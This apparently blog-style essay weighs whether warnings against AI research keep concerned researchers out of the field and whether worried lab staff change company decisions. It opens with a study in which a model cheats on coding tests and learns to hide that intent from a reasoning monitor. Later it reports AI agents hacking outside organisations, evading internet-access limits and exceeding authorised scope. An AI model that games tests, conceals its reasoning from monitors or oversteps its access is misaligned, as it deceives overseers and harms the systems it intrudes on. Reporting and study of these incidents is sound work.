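In March 2025, OpenAI researchers including Leo Gao and Jakub Pachocki published an experiment in which they trained a model on programming tasks. The model sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the task. A second model caught far more of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the first model's actions. The researchers then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the first model still cheated often but no longer mentioned it in its reasoning,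 so the second model missed most of the cheating.

That July, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations jointly urged developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Without this kind of training, the reasoning can contain embarrassing text, which is one reason OpenAI decided not to show users the full version. OpenAI's motives were mixed, since it also wanted to keep competitors from copying the reasoning. But a company interested only in presentable outputs would have little reason to avoid such training, so this is one of the better examples of concerned staff changing how a lab trains its models.

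Refraining from penalising bad thoughts may not be enough to keep a model's written reasoning useful for monitoring. OpenAI has said that this reasoning became harder to monitor in GPT-6 Astra, its 2026 flagship. A lab can make reasoning harder to monitor without penalising bad thoughts, for example by rewarding shorter reasoning or by training a model that can do more of the work without writing it down. Those changes may also make the model cheaper or more capable.

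### Direction and speed

These cases suggest that concerned researchers have changed the direction of AI research, and that some of them also sped it up. Direction can matter even when speed is the same. If two worlds reached the same level of capability in the same year, but people could read the models' reasoning in only one of them, people in that world would have a better chance of noticing a dangerous model.

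The commercial value of the work helps predict which effect will be larger. RLHF made models more obedient and easier to sell, so companies had a strong reason to adopt it and would probably have developed something similar in time. Leaving a model's reasoning alone has little commercial value, so it depends much more on people inside the lab who care about the risk, and the lab can give it up more easily. A graduate who wants to change what gets built can therefore expect to have the most influence over work that her employer would otherwise neglect, and to have to keep defending it.

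## What the careers of influential researchers show

307th fears that warnings against AI research select for researchers who are indifferent to AI risk. If so, we would expect people who voice concern early to stay out of the field or fail to rise in it, and researchers who became prominent recently to be less concerned than those who became prominent before the warnings spread. We can check these predictions against several famous careers, including those of the two professors whom 307th and a critic argued about in 2023.

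### Why people listen to Russell and Bengio

In the comments on *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a critic thought Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio were credible because they were independent from the labs. The user 307th attributed their credibility to their capabilities research and warned that discouraging such research would mean "fewer Stuart Russells and Yoshua Bengios". The critic called this a straw man, saying nobody had argued against the kind of research or writing that had persuaded the two men to take AI risk seriously.

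The critic's reply doesn't refute 307th's explanation of why people listen to Russell and Bengio, because the critic was explaining how the two came to worry about AI. People can take a scientist's fears seriously because of years of technical work, even if the scientist learned to fear AI from a philosopher.

According to the critic, Russell had read the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky almost a decade earlier. The critic admitted to knowing less about Bengio, but said that he had read them too and that some of his graduate students did safety research that contributed little to capabilities. The critic believed that frank talk about the harm done by cutting-edge AI drew such people in, and that Russell would have been much less likely to join a community that didn't try to hold anyone accountable for that harm. On this view, going easy on capabilities research so that more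 allies can become famous would drive away the people 307th wants.

Outsiders do seem to care about technical standing. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Scott Alexander half-jokingly recommended listening to Russell's warnings because Russell was a Berkeley professor who advised the Pentagon's research agency and had written the leading AI textbook. Alexander treated Russell's book *Human Compatible* as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing about. When Russell testified in the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* also introduced him by his credentials.

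But a textbook isn't frontier research. Lex Fridman, introducing an interview in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, said that the book had introduced him and "millions of other people" to AI. Soares asked people to stop pushing the frontier, and few readers would take that as a ban on writing textbooks, although one that trained so many researchers may well have sped the field up. Bengio is a better example for 307th, because his reputation does rest on making neural networks more capable. (Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, and all the leading AI models use them.)

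Geoffrey Hinton's career supports both sides. He left Google in May 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. That fits the critic's point about independence. But his departure made headlines around the world because of his earlier research.

MIRI's history shows how researchers can lose influence when they stop publishing. One commenter on 307th's essay said that MIRI had worked on AI safety before almost anyone else but no longer led the conversation, partly because it had published little of significance since the mid-2010s. Another suspected that MIRI had put research ahead of communicating it while its ideas looked promising. The first commenter's point is somewhat weaker now, since Yudkowsky and Soares reached a large audience in 2025 with a bestselling book rather than technical papers. But a government seeking expert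 advisers might still prefer a professor with a long list of publications.

### When seven researchers became worried

The table compares when each researcher became well known with when they first clearly expressed concern about AI risk. The dates of concern are the latest possible, because researchers may have worried for years before saying so.

| Researcher | Made a reputation through | Concern on record from | Later career |
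|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | A standard AI textbook, 1995 | 2013 | Founded a safety research centre at Berkeley in 2016 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Methods for training neural networks, 1986 and 2012 | 2023 | Left Google to speak about the dangers |
| Yoshua Bengio | Neural networks that model language, 2003 | 2023 | Moved into safety research and policy |
| Shane Legg | Co-founding DeepMind, 2010 | 2008 | Stayed at DeepMind |
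| Ilya Sutskever | Image recognition, 2012 | 2016, in private | Kept building AI, first at OpenAI and then at his own company |
| Jakub Pachocki | Leading the development of GPT-4, 2023 | 2025 | Became and remains OpenAI's chief scientist |
| Yann LeCun | Networks that read handwritten digits, 1989 | Rejects the fear | Led AI research at Meta, then founded a company |

Signing an open letter is poor evidence of when a researcher became concerned about AI risk. In January 2015, Bengio, Hinton and LeCun all signed a Future of Life Institute letter that called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. LeCun has never accepted that AI threatens humanity's existence, so signing the letter can't have required that belief.

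### Famous first, worried later

Hinton and Bengio had each worked on neural networks for more than thirty years before they warned about the risks of AI. Russell became worried sooner. In the last chapter of his textbook's first edition, he already asked what would happen if AI researchers succeeded, though he was not yet warning of danger. In a talk in London in 2013, he listed five candidates for the biggest event in humanity's future and chose superintelligent AI.

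This order of events is a difficulty for 307th's argument. Hinton and Bengio are the kind of researchers 307th says the field stands to lose, but a warning that keeps worried people out of AI would not have kept them out, because neither feared AI when he started. If most influential researchers become concerned only after decades of work, the field will keep producing people like them even if warnings keep worried students out.

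However, students now hear the warnings much earlier. When Bengio began his career in the 1980s, hardly anyone was telling young scientists that AI research might help kill everyone. A similar student today could read that argument before writing a first program and decide to study something else. 307th's filter may therefore keep out people who, in an earlier generation, would have entered the field before they became worried.

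The critic's explanation, that frank talk drew these researchers in, fits Russell better than Hinton and Bengio, who were reacting mainly to what AI systems could do. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He had also come to believe that digital networks have an advantage over brains, because thousands of copies of a model can share what each learns. Bengio traces his change of mind to the months after ChatGPT's release. He wrote in August 2023 that he had been short-sighted to ignore the dangerous uses of his research, and had not paid enough attention to the possibility of losing control of AI.

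Hinton's earlier remarks show that a distant fear may do little to change what a scientist does. In 2015, the New Yorker reported, he told Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton replied that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was talking about governments rather than AI escaping control, and he thought human-level AI was many decades away. In 2023 he said that part of him regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with the normal excuse: "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

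Hinton had once made a sacrifice for his conscience. In 1987 he left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada, partly because he did not want to take money from the Pentagon. He continued the same research in Toronto, where he later taught Sutskever. His refusal changed which country benefited from his work but didn't end his career or slow the field in any obvious way. A researcher who refuses to work for a frontier lab today has a harder choice, because no university can afford to train the most capable models.

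### Shane Legg, who worried from the start

Legg is the clearest case of someone who rose after voicing concern. He ended his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), by warning that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power and urging people to prepare for it. He co-founded DeepMind two years later. In a 2011 LessWrong interview, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. When asked how likely human extinction would be soon after human-level AI arrived, he said, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

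These opinions did not hold him back and may even have helped him, since Yudkowsky, who shared them, helped DeepMind find funding. Legg's career also shows that someone can believe in the danger very early and still choose to spend their working life building AGI.

But Legg rose by starting a company, so no university hiring committee had to approve of his opinions. At the time, most AI researchers thought talk of AGI was eccentric, whether or not the speaker feared it. His success is therefore good evidence that concern didn't prevent a career in AI, but it reveals little about who becomes a professor. 307th also cites Altman's founding of OpenAI as an example of how quickly one concerned person can matter, but the same limit applies because Altman is an entrepreneur rather than a scientist.

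### Worried researchers who kept building

Sutskever became famous in 2012, when he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky built a neural network that recognised objects in photographs far better than competing systems. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI announced its founding, he wrote to Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about an essay by Scott Alexander that questioned OpenAI's plan to share its research. Sutskever agreed that an unscrupulous person could use shared research to build unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, but he kept working towards that goal.

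He later led OpenAI's research as it developed the models ChatGPT was built on. In July 2023 he and Jan Leike announced the Superalignment team, warning that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. He joined the board's attempt to remove Altman that November, left the company in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. The new company said it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it does.

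Pachocki, who received his doctorate in computer science in 2016 and led the development of GPT-4, succeeded him as OpenAI's chief scientist. He has since co-written the research on models that learn to hide their cheating, and in 2026 he asked the leading labs to slow down together. Like Dario Amodei at Anthropic, he has one of the most influential jobs in AI and says publicly that the field is moving dangerously fast.

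Pachocki is a counterexample to the prediction that newly prominent researchers will be less concerned than their elders. He is about thirty years younger than LeCun and more worried. But he and Sutskever fit a different kind of selection. The labs promote people who are able and willing to build powerful AI, which includes some who believe in the risk but excludes anyone whose belief makes them stop. This is partly true by definition, since nobody can direct a frontier lab's research while refusing to do it.

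A field could therefore be full of leaders who sincerely fear a catastrophe, very few of whom would make serious sacrifices to avoid one. The careers of the labs' concerned leaders are evidence only that they believe in the danger, though 307th's essay treats these leaders as a reason to expect "utmost caution". Pachocki goes beyond stating a belief by proposing a joint slowdown, but under his proposal OpenAI would slow down only if its competitors did too.

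### LeCun and the argument from expertise

LeCun had much the same career as Hinton and Bengio, who now disagree with him about AI risk. He worked in Hinton's group in Toronto in 1987 and 1988, and later with Bengio at Bell Labs. All three entered the field long before anyone discouraged students who worried about AI risk, so the filter 307th describes cannot explain why LeCun rejects the other two's fear.

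Another commenter on 307th's essay proposed that knowledge explains such differences, arguing that most arguments for doom appeal to people without a grounding in deep learning (the use of large neural networks) or neuroscience, and that those who study these subjects closely become more optimistic. The commenter's examples of experts who aren't very worried were John Carmack, a programmer who works on AGI, and Jeff Hawkins, who studies the brain. Someone replied that AI researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave an average probability of 14% to an extremely bad outcome. The first commenter pointed to the median of 5%, close to their own estimate, and considered it optimistic.

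If that commenter is right, experts in the field might be unconcerned because they understand AI, rather than because conscientious people have left. But Hinton, Bengio and LeCun understand neural networks about as well as anyone, and they disagree with each other about the risk. Neither their expertise nor a count of famous names on each side settles the question.

The same commenter also said that reading about AI safety tends to worry people, who then compete for safety jobs instead of working on deep learning. As with 307th's filter, fewer concerned people end up doing capabilities research, but the cause is attraction to safety work rather than guilt. Persuading worried students that capabilities research is acceptable might not lead them to do it, because many would still prefer a safety job.

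307th also imagined an AI industry without founders who worried about risk. If OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had never existed, 307th expects that Google Brain, Meta and Nvidia would have led the field and told the public that AI risk was nonsense. LeCun did say something like that while he was at Meta. But Hinton worked at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, for most of a decade before he became the best-known scientist to warn about AI risk. The leaders of that imagined industry might have been less worried on the whole, but they would not all have agreed with LeCun.

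### Can concerned people still become professors?

Universities have hired people who were openly worried about AI risk. Jacob Steinhardt wrote about long-term AI safety while a doctoral student at Stanford, and in 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Berkeley hired him as an assistant professor in 2019. David Krueger co-wrote a research agenda on preventing human extinction from AI in 2020 and joined the University of Cambridge the following year. He is now a professor at the University of Montreal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who studied under Russell, published work on why a machine might resist being switched off and became an assistant professor at MIT in 2021.

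These careers show that voicing concern early doesn't always keep someone from becoming a professor. But Steinhardt and Krueger also published ordinary machine-learning research. As a student, Krueger worked on new ways to train neural networks, and Steinhardt later helped create MMLU, an exam-style test that companies used for years to advertise their models' capabilities. Someone who followed the strictest advice against advancing AI might not have done either. So both men fit 307th's account, in which the filter removes only the worried people who heed the warnings.

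Hadfield-Menell is a better counterexample, because he built his reputation largely on safety research. If a student can earn a professorship that way, avoiding capabilities research need not end an academic career. His case also shows how a concerned professor can influence the next generation of researchers. Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence trains young researchers who already share his worries, and some of them go on to train others. 307th's argument about new professors leaves out this opposing effect.

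Universities used to have a different filter. According to Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher interviewed by Transformer, academics once treated people who worked on alignment as warily as they would missionaries. She now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" and says academia has plenty of students for it. The old prejudice probably kept some researchers who were concerned about AI risk out of academic jobs when Russell and Bengio were already established. If it has weakened while warnings against capabilities research have spread, the share of new professors who are concerned could have risen or fallen.

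Money and computing power may also matter more than either filter. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff. Krueger told the outlet that many researchers feel they must work in industry to study the best models. These pressures affect all researchers, but worried ones have an extra reason to leave academia, because the dangerous systems are at the labs. Sam Bowman, a New York University professor who had urged his colleagues to take AI risk more seriously, went to Anthropic. A move like his lowers the share of concerned researchers at universities and raises it at a lab, without anyone leaving the field.

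307th offered one piece of evidence about a whole institution, Bengio's account to an interviewer of how colleagues at Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, responded to his change of mind. He said the most frequent reaction came from people who worried about AI's current harms, such as discrimination, and feared that talk of "science-fiction-sounding risks" would distract from them. 307th cited this as a sign that researchers generally don't take AI risk seriously unless their group has selected them for it. But colleagues can object to a change of priorities without thinking the danger imaginary, and Bengio was describing the most common response rather than counting opinions.

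Nobody seems to have published a count of new AI professors by their attitude to AI risk. Lists of people who signed public statements include many professors, but they don't show how many others were asked or agreed without signing. A useful count would require a confidential survey of every assistant professor whom a fixed set of departments appointed each year. The survey would also need to cover whether they were worried before they began their doctorates, because 307th's filter never applied to those who became worried afterwards.

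### The people nobody can name

Famous careers are a biased sample. People discuss Hinton's fears because he was already famous, and an unknown researcher who had the same fears in 1990 would have left no record. As a result, concern seems to follow fame more often than it does. Public statements can also lag behind private ones by years. Sutskever's 2016 email became public only in 2024, when OpenAI released it in its legal dispute with Musk. Without that dispute, he would seem to have become concerned several years later than he did.

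Lists of influential AI researchers omit the people who matter most to 307th's argument, such as a gifted student who read the warnings in 2023 and became a doctor instead. The careers of Legg, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell show that concerned people can succeed, but not how many others like them stayed away. Nor do they show how many people lost interest in AI for unrelated reasons, or would have achieved little if they had stayed.

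The careers in the table also began too early to show whether the public appeals to stop advancing AI, which became prominent in 2023, affected who starts a doctorate. All the researchers had begun working in AI or computer science by 2015, and the three younger professors had their posts by 2021. A student who decided in 2023 not to start a five-year doctorate would have finished around 2028, and might have become a professor then or a few years later. Any effect will therefore hardly show among professors before the end of the decade, and will take longer to show among famous ones.

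The effect could appear sooner at companies than at universities. Sutskever did his most celebrated work as a student, and Pachocki became OpenAI's chief scientist eight years after finishing his doctorate. Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT model, had no doctorate. An engineer who turned down a job at a lab in 2023 might, had they accepted, have been leading a research team there by 2026. Promotions at the labs would therefore provide an earlier test of 307th's claim than university appointments would.

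## Whether employees' concern changes company decisions

Employees who worry about AI risk can make a frontier lab safer through their own work or by changing what its leaders decide. Influence over leaders is hard to prove, because a company that does what its worried employees want may also be responding to an accident, a new law, its customers or its leaders' own fears.

### Google in 2018 and OpenAI in 2023

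In 2018, Google was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. The New York Times and Gizmodo reported that about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to pull out, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

No law or accident forced Google to leave Project Maven, and the Pentagon wanted it to stay, so the protest and the publicity around it are the most likely cause of its exit. Fewer than 5% of Google's roughly 85,000 employees signed the protest letter, but giving in to them cost Google little. The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million at first, and even the $250 million a year that internal emails reportedly forecast would have been under 0.2% of Google's revenue. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors,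 so the protest changed who did the work but didn't stop it. In 2025 Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons.

Google and OpenAI employees tried something similar with an open letter in 2026, after Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms at the time. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the signatories accused the government of trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in. They hoped to prevent this by showing where staff at both companies stood.

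OpenAI's staff had already shown much greater power in November 2023, after the board removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of staff, or more than 700 of about 770 people, signed a letter demanding his return. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

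The 95% of staff who signed the letter weren't necessarily indifferent to AI risk. The board had not given safety as its reason for removing Altman, and Ilya Sutskever signed even though he had voted for the removal. Employees also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Several of the people most worried about AI risk, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike, apparently did not sign, though Leike called on the board to resign. They were too heavily outnumbered to stop their colleagues. Employees can overrule a board by threatening to leave together, but they may use that power to protect a chief executive as easily as to slow him down.

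### What OpenAI promised its safety staff

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over four years. This was a smaller promise than it sounded, because the amount would not grow with the company. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the team's share would have been 1.25% of the total by 2027.

A person from the team told TechCrunch that OpenAI often refused requests for even a fraction of the computing power it had promised. After resigning in May 2024, Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. When OpenAI disbanded the team, it said it would spread the work across the company. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, promised more safety work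 for each new model and said they would delay releases if safety required it.

Few employees are better placed to influence a company than this team was. Sutskever, one of its two leaders, had co-founded OpenAI. The company had made its promise publicly, but had published no schedule that outsiders could check. It is still unclear why the team received less computing power than promised. ChatGPT's success had increased demand for the same chips, and Sutskever had lost his board seat after the attempt to remove Altman.

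In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter known as "A Right to Warn". Six of them withheld their names, The Hill reported. They argued that employees are among the few people who can hold the labs to account while governments don't, but that confidentiality agreements keep them quiet. According to The Spokesman-Review, they also thought the labs had "strong financial incentives" to limit oversight. They asked the companies to:

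- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- not retaliate against employees who go public after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had given up its non-disparagement agreements a few weeks before the letter, after the outcry over Kokotajlo's case, so the letter did not cause that change. Since January 2026, a California law has protected employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Nobody has shown how much the letter contributed to the law, but legal protection is harder for a lab to withdraw than a promise.

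### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic probably has the strongest reputation of any frontier lab for employing people who worry about AI risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

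Competition, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, explains this change better than indifference does. Some employees may have opposed the new policy, and others may have accepted it to keep the company influential. Either way, the company gave up the pledge despite having many worried employees.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI capabilities could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Gold 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). They neither asked for an immediate pause nor promised to stop work themselves.

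An unofficial copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories from that day, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 |
| OpenAI | 330 |
| Google | 191 |
| Meta | 62 |
| Others | 18 |

The total later reached 1,386. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a rough guess by Jasmine Wang, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, that this was 8% to 10% of all frontier lab employees. That would mean the labs employ about 14,000 to 17,000 people. Google and Meta have far more employees than that, but most of them don't work on frontier AI, so the percentage depends heavily on whom she counted. The total may also leave out employees who agreed with the letter but didn't sign it, and it is a poor measure of belief in extinction, because someone worried only about cyberattacks could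 have signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond to Gold. Supporting the letter required little of the companies, because it asked the government to act and committed no lab to anything. Many of the signatories were also company leaders. Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among them. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Since these leaders signed the letter or helped to write it, they can hardly have been giving in to it.

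Employees may have influenced company leaders less visibly, by giving them vocabulary. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, credits Wang with coining the term "pacing". Altman was using the word in interviews by the day the letter appeared, and Amodei put it in the title of his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If Wang did coin the term, an employee gave the leaders of two labs a way to talk about slowing down, though they may already have wanted to do so.

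### The pauses and the shelved model

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed several pieces of work. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India reported OpenAI's September pause, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model.

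| Reported | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Trigger or stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models close to release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run, until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and worries about its next model's hacking ability |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks | Its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests |
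| 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent got round limits on its internet access |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model, for at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment |

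Staff had called for caution before all of these decisions, but the first four also followed an incident or a worrying test result. The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) describes a company-wide meeting in September at which Altman said OpenAI might slow down, perhaps together with other labs. Employees had been voicing fears in public for weeks, Pachocki was calling for voluntary slowdowns, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Any of these, or his own fears, could have influenced Altman.

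Customers' needs could also explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A business that gives an agent access to its systems will not want the agent to exceed its instructions, so even executives who thought the idea of AI causing extinction was absurd might have held the model back. Worried staff may still have contributed by designing demanding tests and reporting the results honestly. No published account identifies who argued for shelving the model or establishes whether anyone had to persuade Altman.

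Anthropic's November delay is the hardest to attribute to an accident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident had caused it. He called the six-week delay very substantial in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier work to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

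Six days before Amodei announced the delay, Axios reported that staff and leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic were clashing, based on more than two dozen interviews. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, says some employees thought the companies' unreleased models might never be safe to release, and some wanted all new training to stop. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* adds that several believed executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

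Anthropic had planned to start the training in November, so it had probably decided on the delay before the article appeared, although the sequence of events suggests that staff pressure caused the delay. The arguments behind the article may have influenced the decision, but Amodei had publicly favoured a slower pace since September, so his own opinion could explain the decision by itself.

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause in February, then voluntarily delayed training in November. It had the same chief executive throughout, and there is no evidence that its staff became much more worried in between. This suggests that a company can make either kind of decision with a similarly concerned workforce. The more obvious change was outside the company, where the year's incidents and the political reaction to them had made caution easier to defend.

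### What employees say they changed

The most direct evidence of employees' influence concerns politics rather than training. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

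An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, saying that the company's technology and how quickly it was advancing ultimately determined its policies. Other people close to the companies pointed to the political backlash against AI, saying that executives had come to expect regulation and wanted to shape it in their favour. Employee pressure and the backlash could both have played a part, since a threat to resign is more persuasive when voters are angry too.

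Curi's report gives a good reason to think executives listen to researchers. The best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor said chief executives must take safety seriously to keep them. One person close to the US administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. That person wanted the company to behave differently, so this is at least not an employee exaggerating their own influence.

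In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Rob Wiblin argues that objections from staff and outsiders have achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. One of his examples is a federal AI bill that Anthropic drafted. Under the draft, only the Commerce Secretary could have asked a court to halt a model's training, and any order would have lapsed after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The bill would also have overridden several state AI laws.

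After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state laws, though apparently without letting states halt training themselves. Much of that criticism came from outsiders, so the change is weak evidence of what staff can do alone. Wiblin also complains that Anthropic promoted the draft privately, which made it hard for employees to object in time. This is an example of the divided information that Kovarik describes, since concerned employees can't oppose a decision they don't know about.

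### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and all three had spoken publicly about AI risk. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article published in the Hindustan Times, says OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its models' designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff examined their phones and found that some of the researchers had set messages to that person to disappear.

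The three denied leaking company secrets. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni's claim that the stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the rules for working with outsiders were still developing during the investigation, and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. Its research leaders said in a statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that the breach went beyond what the three had described, but they did not say how.

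Outsiders can't tell who is right without the results of OpenAI's investigation. Even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could discourage objections, because employees who don't know what the three did can't tell what would get them fired too. The dismissals didn't silence everyone, since two dozen sources spoke to Axios several weeks later. But they spoke anonymously, and an anonymous complaint in the press helps a manager less than an engineer who can explain which test was inadequate.

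Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* proposes that employees organise to protect themselves. American law protects workers who act together over their working conditions, even without an official union. Employees who strike over a safety issue unrelated to those conditions lose that protection, but the essay argues that labs would struggle to fire dozens of their best researchers without badly harming themselves. It also suggests that employees of competing labs could agree to refuse the same work. If Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff to build a model whose reasoning was harder to monitor because Anthropic would otherwise do it first, they could ask Anthropic's staff to refuse as well.

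This would address the race directly, which a protest at a single lab can't do. But a union would do what its members wanted, and in November 2023 OpenAI's employees organised to bring Altman back. If Wang's guess about the July letter is roughly right, a union committed to slowing AI would start with a small minority of employees. It might still succeed if that minority included the people whose departure would hurt the labs most.

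### Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic

If concerned employees make companies more careful, Anthropic should handle incidents better than OpenAI. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI had little choice but to go public, since Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. Anthropic's announcement on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems was more voluntary, but it came about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents went back to April. The delay counts against Anthropic only if it had known about the incidents for much of that time.

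Both companies then paused some training and gave inside access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic offered METR's staff access similar to an employee's, but excluded the designs of its models. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. Anthropic looks slightly more open.

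Two companies are too few for a useful comparison, and their incidents differed in severity and in who discovered them. Each company also knew what the other had done. OpenAI also has concerned staff, since 330 of its employees signed the July letter on the first day. A lab where hardly anyone worried would make a better contrast, but outsiders couldn't compare its incidents if the lab failed to notice them or hid them.

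### When something goes wrong

People who want concerned researchers to stay can reasonably reply to this thin record that employees' attitudes matter little day to day, when leaders and competition determine what gets built, but matter a great deal after an incident. Someone then has to recognise that an odd result is dangerous, report it and not dismiss it as a glitch. The commenter who expected labs without worried staff to cover up more of the year's incidents was making this argument.

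Korbak's role in the Hugging Face investigation gives some support to the idea that employees' concern changes company decisions. He was METR's technical contact at OpenAI while METR and Redwood examined the company's internal records. A less concerned employee might have answered their questions more grudgingly, though OpenAI's leaders still had to approve the access. Hugging Face would have exposed the attack whatever OpenAI's staff believed, but the staff's attitudes could have had more effect on how much the public learned about its causes.

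Investigators could use the labs' records to test whether employees' concern changes decisions. For each incident, they would need to know who noticed it first, how long each person took to pass it on, what staff recommended, and what leaders decided. Incidents that no outsider had discovered would be the most informative, because the company could have kept them secret. The records would also have to include near misses and objections that leaders rejected. Otherwise investigators would mostly see the occasions when staff succeeded or complained to a reporter.

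If a lab's staff take turns monitoring its models, chance largely determines who sees an alert first. An independent body could survey those staff confidentially about AI risk beforehand, then check whether the worried ones reported similar alerts sooner or more often than their colleagues. It would also have to count false alarms, since an employee who reports everything may lead managers to stop listening. If worried employees reported real problems faster but leaders made the same decisions, their concern would have given the lab better information without making it more cautious.
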